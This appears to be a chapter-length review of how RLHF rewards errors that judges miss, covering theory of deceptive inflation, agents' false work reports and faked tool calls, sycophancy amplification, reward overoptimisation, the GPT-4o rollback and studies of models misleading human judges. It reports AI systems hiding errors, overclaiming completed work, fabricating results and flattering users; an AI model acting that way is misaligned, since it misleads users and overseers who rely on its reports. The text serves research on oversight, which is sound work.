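Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from judges in this position. Write h for everything that happened in a run, G(h) for its true quality and o for the part the judge sees, such as a log. The judge forms a belief B(h | o), the probability that h happened given o, and values the log at

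V(o) = Σ B(h | o) × G(h),

where the sum runs over every h the judge considers possible. The judge then chooses between two logs according to

P(judge prefers o₁ to o₂) = σ( V(o₁) − V(o₂) ).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the judge's estimates in place of scores. The imaginary judge is more capable than any real one, because they know exactly what they want and weigh every possibility. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

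Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns V rather than G, apart from a constant. Training then favours the policy π with the highest value of

J_obs(π) = the average of V(o) over the policy's runs,

while the developers want the highest J(π), the average of G(h). J is true quality and J_obs is human approval. The two would be equal if the judge reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaves, because the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out. Judges rarely know that much, especially while training keeps changing the policy.

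### How trusting judges reward hidden errors

In the first of two examples by Lang and colleagues, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The driver earns 1 point and CUDA earns 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can run the CUDA installation with a setting that discards error messages. If the installation fails with that setting on, the agent loses 5 + r points, where r measures how much the user minds the failure being hidden.

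If the log ends after the driver, there are two explanations. Either the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a total of −4 − r. If the judge gives the second explanation a probability p_H, the silent log is worth

V(silent) = 1 − p_H(5 + r).

A visible failure is worth −4, so a judge will prefer the silent log whenever p_H, the probability they assign to it hiding a failure, is below 5 / (5 + r). When r is 1, the threshold is about 83%, so even a judge who is 80% sure that the silent log hides a failure will prefer it to a log that shows one.

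Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, r is 1 and the judge thinks both explanations equally likely.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True quality | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on human approval selects the policy that hides errors. As with the robot hand, the reward model correctly predicts the judge's approval, but the judge approves of behavior that doesn't deserve it. When Lang and colleagues varied p_H and r in simulation, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the values the formula predicts.

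### How distrustful judges reward needless detail

Suspicious judges cause a different problem. In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation logs only errors, so a successful installation produces the same log as no attempt. The agent can instead print a long log that proves the installation succeeded, but the user would rather not see that log. A success with the default log is worth 5 points, a success with the long log 5 − r, and a failure −1.

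The next table again uses a 50% chance of success and r = 1, and leaves out the points for Python. When the log ends after Python, the trusting judge thinks there is a 90% chance that NumPy is installed, and the distrustful judge thinks the chance is 10%.

| What the agent does after installing Python | True quality | Approval, trusting judge | Approval, distrustful judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
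| Installs NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The distrustful judge's choices lead to the long log, and the trusting judge's lead to an agent that doesn't install NumPy. No level of trust leads to the quiet installation. Stopping always gets more approval, because a quiet success looks the same as stopping and a failure looks worse. Telling judges to be more or less suspicious would therefore only change which wrong policy they reward.

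### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define an error for each of these two failures. The overestimation error is the amount by which the judge's estimate exceeds the run's true quality, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the estimate falls short of the true quality, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging each error over a policy's runs lets them compare the policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one.

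- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also earns more approval.
- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true quality.

Hiding the CUDA errors is deceptive inflation, and printing the long NumPy log is overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked. The supervisor learns more about the past week, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

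Their main theorem is that a policy that maximises approval but not true quality must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that maximises true quality but not approval. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, approval minus true quality equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Moving from the quality-maximising policy to the approval-maximising one raises approval and lowers true quality, so this difference grows. The overestimation error must therefore have risen, the underestimation error must have fallen, or both. A rise in overestimation error is deceptive inflation because approval rose too, and a fall in underestimation error is overjustification because true quality fell too.

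The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that the judge chooses as the formula describes. It also assumes enough data and training to find the policy with the most approval. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, because it learns from the same choices.

The theorem shows the direction of the error but not its size, and neither definition involves intent. The labels can also be broader than their names suggest. For example, the agent that skips installing NumPy to please a trusting judge meets both definitions, even though it justifies nothing. The judge would have slightly underestimated the quiet installation, and skipping it removes that underestimate.

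### Why knowing the judge's beliefs may not be enough

Developers can try to correct for this by modelling what the judge believed had happened. Lang and colleagues prove that even with a correct model of those beliefs, several reward functions can fit all the comparisons equally well, and they call this remaining uncertainty *ambiguity*. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if their expected values under the judge's beliefs differ by the same constant for every log.

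The CUDA example contains such an ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the judge thinks both cases are equally likely, we can infer from the judge's choices only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 points on average. Both could be worth 10, or a success with error messages left on could be worth 0 and a success with them switched off could be worth 20. More comparisons of these logs would not rule out the second possibility, and a policy trained on those values would switch off error messages every time.

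The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The judge is unsure about only one log, which has two possible explanations. The value of one explanation follows from other logs that the judge reads correctly, and the value of the other follows by subtraction.

Lang and colleagues tested belief modelling in a small simulation with r set to 1, using four settings in which the standard method learned the wrong policy.

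| Setting | Truly best policy | Standard method | With beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, p_H = 0.5 | Install, log errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, p_H = 0.9 | Stop after the driver | Install, log errors | Stop after the driver |
| NumPy, trusting judge | Install quietly | Stop after Python | Install quietly |
| NumPy, distrustful judge | Install quietly | Install with the long log | Install quietly |

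Modelling the judge's beliefs produced the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the first because of the ambiguity described above. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. Only the two NumPy cases are therefore reliable successes, because their comparisons contain enough information to identify what the judge wants.

The simulation also gave the learning algorithm the judge's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, which no developer has. Another of the paper's theorems limits the damage from small mistakes about the beliefs, but only where there is no ambiguity to begin with. A larger difficulty is that real judges don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* instead describes judges as estimating how strongly a run shows the features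 they care about. It proves that a sufficiently flexible substitute for the true belief model can be good enough, and proposes building one from a large AI model, but doesn't test that proposal.

### Agents that write their own reports

In both installation examples, the agent can hide an error message but can't write a false log entry. Lang and colleagues deliberately exclude systems that tell judges directly what they did. Many agents now do this, and a judge may read only their final report.

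*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) checked such reports against records of what the agents did. The researchers gave agents built on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service. All the files fitted in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

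In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those runs, it claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that disclosed an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the remaining files still needed checking.

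These rates apply to tasks that the researchers designed to be demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about ordinary use. It examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". A judge who checked only that the tests had passed and the changes had been uploaded would have approved the work.

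Neither study shows that judging agents by their reports during training caused these claims. The most direct evidence that it can do so is OpenAI's explanation of false claims by its earlier model o3. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change and were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. This figure can't show whether the change helped, because there is no version trained the old way to compare it with.

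Smyth and colleagues also suggest an explanation that doesn't require a deceived judge. If the training tasks were so easy that the agent always did what it reported, training would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on longer and more tedious tasks.

Scoring rules can also reward false claims. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), tests of tool use typically give the same score to an invented result and an honest report of failure when both lead to a wrong answer. If a judge accepts even a few invented results, an agent scores higher on average by inventing them than by admitting failure.

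### Giving judges more of the evidence

Showing judges the full record removes the problem, but reading it takes time. The largest task set used by Smyth and colleagues contains about 381,000 tokens, or roughly 285,000 words, which would take about 20 hours just to read. A program can check some claims instead. Smyth and colleagues used one to find out which files an agent had opened, and developers could check the claim "I read every file" in the same way.

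An AI judge can do more of the checking. Yang and colleagues built one that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct, so much of the benefit came from telling the judge what to look for.

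A judge that sees the full record can still reach the wrong verdict. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI judges may pass a run that ends with a polished confirmation even though the booking failed. Mohammadi's step-checking judge had the opposite weakness. It caught every fault that left the reply unchanged, but only 18% of the false promises inserted into the reply. Judges therefore need instructions to check both the steps and the reply.

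The agent must also be unable to alter the record. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 records. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read the records.

Developers who can't inspect every run in full can inspect a random sample in full and look only at the report for the rest. Lang and colleagues recommend exploring this mixture. Suppose a quick look at the report takes 3 minutes and a full inspection takes an hour. If every run gets the quick look and one in ten also gets the full inspection, the average time per run rises from 3 minutes to 9.

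The penalty for a false claim then has to make up for the runs that nobody inspects. Suppose an honest admission of failure scores 0, a false claim that the judge believes scores 1, and a false claim exposed by inspection scores −k. If developers inspect a fraction f of runs and always find the false claims, such a claim earns (1 − f) − fk on average. It stops paying when

k > (1 − f) / f.

If one run in ten is inspected, the penalty has to be more than 9 times the reward for a run that judges believe succeeded, and this rises to more than 99 times if only one in a hundred is inspected. Developers would probably have to set such a penalty themselves, because the differences between a reward model's scores reflect how consistently judges choose one output over another, not how serious a fault is.

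Sampling also fails if the reward model's only input is the report. The model then has to give identical reports the same score, so it can't use what the inspectors found to tell an honest run from a dishonest one. Developers also need to give it the record, or at least the results of checks on the record.

Another way to save reading time is to have the agent select the evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software through the screen, describes a method that trains agents to take screenshots proving that they finished the task. The judge looks at a few images instead of the whole record. But the agent chooses the screenshots, so it may learn to leave out what went wrong. The survey also describes judges that gather evidence themselves, which avoids this risk but adds work to every judgement.

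Finally, judges can question the system about what it did. Lang and colleagues suggest this, but note that it depends on extracting the system's knowledge and expressing it in terms people understand, which remains an unsolved problem. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a challenged claim took users 4.3 further messages on average and the agent about 13 minutes of recorded work. The researchers selected cases in which the agent eventually admitted the problem, so these cases don't show how often a challenge gets a truthful answer. Asking the agent "Did you run the tests?" produces only another report, but a judge can get evidence by watching the agent run them again, which takes as long as the tests do.

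## How training against the reward model enlarges the judges' errors

A judge who watches every step of an agent's work can still slightly favour the wrong answer. Suppose judges prefer an answer that endorses a user's mistake in 60% of comparisons. How often the trained system endorses mistakes then depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly training pushes the policy towards outputs with high learned reward. Under strong pressure, this 60% preference can lead the system to endorse mistakes almost every time.

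### How a small preference becomes a common behaviour

Shapira and colleagues worked out the mechanism for sycophancy. They start from the formula that Rafailov and colleagues also used for the best policy under a KL penalty. With t for the pressure, which is 1 divided by the penalty coefficient β, it reads

π_t(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × e^( t × r(x, y) ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

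Suppose that when a user states a false belief, the starting policy wrongly agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. The judges prefer agreement 60% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.41, as it did for the fluent wrong answer, so let every correcting answer score 0 and every agreeing answer 0.41. At pressure 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.41, or 1.5, and the policy wrongly agrees 27% of the time. At pressure 4, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 four times, and the rate rises to 56%. At pressure 10 (β = 0.1), the rate is 94%, although the judges' preference for agreement is still 60%.

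The same reasoning applies to any behaviour that an output either shows or doesn't, such as leaving out a warning. Write p for the share of the starting policy's outputs that show the behaviour, m₁ for the average of e^(t × r) among those outputs, and m₀ for the same average among the rest. Then

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The behaviour therefore spreads exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, that is, when it is over-represented among high-reward outputs. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting policy rarely makes the mistake. If that policy agreed wrongly only 1% of the time, pressure 4 would raise the rate to 5% rather than 56%, but pressure 10 would still raise it to 37%.

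These figures assume that the reward model was fitted to unlimited data and that training reaches the exact optimum of its objective. Real training only approximates that optimum, and other qualities also affect the scores, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

### Why average scores can mislead

At low pressure, a behaviour spreads if outputs that show it have a higher average reward than outputs that don't. At high pressure, the few outputs with the highest scores matter most. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are exceptionally warm, score 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.15, so training appears to favour correction.

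| Pressure | Share of answers that wrongly agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 20% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 4 | 97% |

Developers who trained lightly would see sycophancy fall and might reasonably decide to train harder. Shapira and colleagues also give an example of the opposite pattern, in which agreement rises at first and then falls because of a few outstanding corrections.

Counting how often judges choose the agreeing answer can also mislead developers. When the Bradley-Terry model fits, the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average for correcting answers equals the average log-odds that judges choose the agreeing answer. Suppose judges choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet agreeing answers score 0.09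 points lower on average than correcting ones. To predict the effect of training, developers need the reward scores, including those at the top of the range.

### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues measured those scores with questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer, for instance by asking whether muscle can turn into fat and saying they think it can. In others, the user challenges the model's previous answer and asks whether it is sure. For each request, the researchers had a model write 64 answers under a hidden instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and to correct the user. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

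Agreeing with the user scored higher on average than correcting them for roughly 30–40% of requests. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Correction scored higher on most requests, so training on these reward models would not make a policy more sycophantic everywhere. But most of the requests were quiz questions with known answers, and a reward model is more likely to score the correct answer higher on such questions than on requests for medical or personal advice.

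The two hidden instructions may also have changed the style of the answers, which could explain part of the gap. Answers written under the instruction to support the user are likely to sound more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. This matters less for developers than for the theory, because training would reward the agreeing answers either way.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts how answers change as selection for high learned reward gets stronger. They used *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N answers from a policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. A larger N makes the selection stronger without changing the policy. As N grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on requests where agreement had scored higher on average, and less often on the other requests.

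This result was partly inevitable because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. It is still informative because the gap came from answers that one model was instructed to write, yet it predicted the direction of the result for answers that a different model wrote freely. The researchers also compared one publicly available model before and after reinforcement learning and found the trained version more sycophantic, but one pair of models is not enough to establish how common that is.

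Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly higher than every correcting one, a policy that agrees 20% of the time would produce at least one agreeing answer in 59% of draws of four and 97% of draws of sixteen, and the reward model would pick an agreeing answer in all of those draws. A gap of 0.01 would have the same effect as a gap of 0.41. In practice, answers also differ in other qualities that change the order of their scores, which weakens the effect.

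### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. To keep the policy from agreeing more often than it did at the start, the penalty has to be

λ = (1 / t) × log( m₁ / m₀ ),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the first example, this equals the reward gap of 0.41 at every pressure. Agreeing and correcting answers then score the same, and the rate of wrong agreement stays at 20%. In the example with a few exceptionally warm answers, the penalty depends on the pressure: none at pressure 1, 0.53 at pressure 2 and 1.25 at pressure 4.

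Many policies would satisfy the condition, including the untrained one. The researchers prove that this penalty produces the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would have produced, so it disturbs the rest of the training as little as possible. Calculating a separate penalty for every request would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty that holds the average rate steady. Neither version brings sycophancy below its starting level, so developers who think 20% is too high need a larger penalty or a better starting policy.

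The penalty also depends on a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs. An answer can endorse a belief through what it includes, without stating that the user is right. Suppose the detector misses a quarter of the agreeing answers. The starting policy then produces 15% detectable agreement and 5% undetectable agreement, and the penalty removes the advantage of only the detectable kind. At pressure 4, wrong agreement rises to 34% in total, and well over half of it is undetectable. At pressure 10, it rises to 79%, as training replaces detectable agreement with undetectable agreement.

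Developers also have to know which beliefs are false. They can look up the answers to quiz questions, but checking a patient's theory about their symptoms may require the same expertise that the judges lacked. Penalizing all agreement instead would punish the system for confirming true beliefs.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Neither group has shown that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

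### Over-optimising the reward model

In these examples the reward model imitated the judges perfectly. Real reward models also make mistakes of their own, and training exploits those too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and their experiment became the standard one. Later researchers still start from the paper's curves, although the models it used are long obsolete.

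Measuring human approval at every stage of training would have required too many comparisons, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 of them, and held back the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

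The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b × d) for best-of-N sampling, and

R(d) = d(a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning,

where R is the gain over the starting policy and the constants a and b depend on the reward model. With best-of-N sampling, the gain peaks at d = a / 2b and is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Beyond that point, the gold model would prefer the policy that had never been trained. The researchers fitted the best-of-N curve to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

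Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Developers include the KL penalty partly to prevent over-optimisation. It made training settle earlier, but at a given distance from the starting policy, policies trained with the penalty were no better than those trained without it, so stopping early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

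They connect the fall to *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Noise in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. If the learned reward were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the learned reward and never drop. The more likely cause is that training moves the policy towards outputs unlike any in the comparisons. For example, if the longer answer was better in every comparison, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

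The same problem occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A correction for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

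Gao and colleagues could not say exactly how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√( min( log M, K ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. More training is wasted or harmful once K exceeds log M, and more data is wasted if K is too small to use it. The logarithm also makes progress slow. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter.

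Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak scores closely, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in most settings, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root. They tested best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and left policy training and human judges to future work.

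### Mistakes that judges can notice and mistakes they share

The gold model in these experiments stands in for the human judges, so the falling curve means that human approval falls. As with the endless rallies in Pong, collecting new comparisons during training would reveal the problem. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score.

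The researchers' experiments leave out the case where the judges are wrong, which they name as the main limitation of their work. They call such errors an additional source of over-optimisation and give the robot hand as an example.

The agreeing answers belong to this second case. Suppose developers check the policy trained at pressure 4 by asking fresh judges to compare its answers with the starting policy's. The new judges share the 60% preference, so they choose the trained policy's answer 53.6% of the time, even though it agrees wrongly in 56% of cases, compared with 20% for the starting policy. At pressure 10, they choose it 57% of the time. Approval keeps rising while the answers get worse, so the developers see no peak that would show them when to stop.

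Repeated rounds of comparisons help correct the reward model's mistakes, but they can also compound the judges' errors. If each round measures its KL penalty from the policy that the previous round produced, four rounds at pressure 1 multiply the odds of agreement by 1.5 four times. The rate of agreement then reaches 56%, the same as after one round at pressure 4.

Developers can tell some of these cases apart by tracking learned reward and fresh human approval together. If learned reward rises and approval falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model. If both rise, the policy may be improving or may be exploiting the judges, and developers need a more reliable source than the judges to tell which.

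### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced that ambiguity when it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

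OpenAI published two accounts. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update focused "too much on short-term feedback" and did not allow for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

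A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores agreeing with a false belief 0.5 points below correcting it, while the thumbs signal scores agreeing 1 point above. If the thumbs signal gets 10% of the weight, agreeing scores 0.35 points lower overall, and training suppresses it. At 40%, agreeing scores 0.1 points higher, and training reinforces it. The switch happens at a weight of one third, with both signals unchanged. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and it describes the thumbs signal as one of several changes that "may have played a part", so the episode is consistent with the theory but does not confirm it.

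Several checks failed to stop the release:

- The tests on fixed sets of requests, which covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
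- Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. They mostly discussed its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI followed the users' verdict despite the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied on much the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to win. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of this danger in 2019. The trial's users may not have been the people who had pressed the buttons, but they could easily have shared their liking for agreeable answers.

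After the rollback, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the trial results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. When training on feedback, it said, it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may reduce the reward for flattery that people tire of, but users can stay satisfied with a false answer for years if they never discover the error.

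A later method resembles the penalty on agreement. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), GPT-5's 2025 technical report describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on that report, quotes OpenAI's own test scores, which fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). It describes this as a welcome improvement but raises the concern that training against obvious flattery will eventually teach models a subtler kind. Training against a detector that misses some agreement would have that effect.

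### Measurements from 2026

Whether recent models still appear sycophantic depends heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested small models from the GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5 families, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and others on questions in the style of Sharma and colleagues. The questions checked whether a model would echo the user's opinion, withdraw a correct answer when challenged or accept a false premise. The rate of sycophantic answers was 0% in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question type and prompting method, and the highest rate was 6.7%. The paper attributes these low rates to the test having become too easy, and its samples were small.

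*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found far higher rates of sycophancy on tasks that combine images and text. GPT-5.4 Mini gave sycophantic answers in 43% of single exchanges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Gemini 3 Flash in 17%, averaged over five kinds of user pressure that included plain statements, appeals to authority and social pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 0% on every type of question in the other test. The wording of the pressure also mattered, with Gemini 3 Flash giving sycophantic answers 31% of the time when the user made a plain statement but only 10% when the user expressed conviction.

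One explanation for the difference is that developers have trained their models on requests resembling the older tests, which have been public since 2023. Another is that models are more confident about the facts in ordinary text questions than about what an image shows. The theory predicts the second effect, because training has little to amplify if the policy almost never makes a mistake at the start. Neither paper's results can distinguish between the two explanations.

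These rates also don't show how much of the behaviour comes from human judgements, because the researchers tested finished models. Training for a different quality can produce the same behaviour. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. To isolate the judges' contribution, researchers would need to test versions of the same model from before and after training on comparisons, using the same requests. Companies have those versions but rarely release them.

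## Checking whether training has made wrong outputs more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained their own models so that they could ask people to judge outputs from before and after training on human approval. They report that people accepted a much larger share of the wrong outputs from the models after training. This is still the main experiment on the question, although later researchers found faults in the training that probably inflated the result.

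### One model, before and after

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model answers a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had already determined the right answers. In the second, a model writes a Python program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counts as correct only if it passes all of its tests, 34 on average.

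Both models had 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained them to imitate good answers and then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- For questions, a *task-specific* reward model, fitted to 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about such passages.
- Also for questions, a *general* reward model, fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.
- For programs, a rule that gave 1 point if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

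The rule for programs stood in for human verdicts because no large collection of them existed. In a pilot study, judges had mostly relied on their own simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. The correlation between the rule's verdicts and the judges' was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one judge's verdicts and another's (0.63).

Thirty-five judges from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to check each answer to a question. They could see the whole passage, but reading it all would take about 15 minutes. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run the code. The judges earned more for correct verdicts, didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and never saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-step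 scale, and a rating above 50% counted as approval.

| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific, questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General, questions | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests, programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable training, gives a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model.

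Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 in each setting. With samples of that size, chance could explain a difference of up to about 13 points, but the rates rose by 18 to 24. The judges also worked at least as hard on the trained version's output. They used the full three minutes on both versions' answers, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained version's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

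The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the judges in the two question settings and for 90% in programming, so the average rise probably wasn't caused by a few gullible judges. The programming result is the least certain because it depends on only ten people. Its p-value, the probability of an average rise at least that large if training had no effect, was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

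### How the wrong outputs changed

Both versions invented evidence for their answers. The untrained version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and judges noticed. In a question about the funding of open-access journals, the trained version made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The untrained version also sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, while the trained version argued more consistently for its choice.

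Each question had only two options, so every wrong answer to it was the same. The rise in false positives on questions therefore came from the arguments for those answers.

Wrong programs from the trained version often passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote, while those from the untrained version usually failed the first. The trained version's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled branching. Judges who couldn't follow the logic relied on running tests instead. The trained version also made fewer of the mistakes that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

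In one pair of programs, the trained version's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained version's passed 58.3%, but only the trained version's program passed every test the judge wrote. In other published pairs, the trained version's program failed fewer tests. Some of the rise could therefore come from programs that were closer to being right. Comparing wrong programs that pass similar shares of the full tests would separate this effect from wrong programs becoming more convincing.

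### Training on correctness instead

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for right answers and programs that passed every test. Judges then assessed 160 of the 250 questions used in each task. Correctness rose, human approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, were the main cause of the more convincing errors.

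The comparison also shows a drawback of rewarding only the answers. On the passage questions, training didn't reward the model for explaining its answers well, and its arguments often left judges unsure. Since "unsure" didn't count as approval, a more accurate model could get a lower approval rate.

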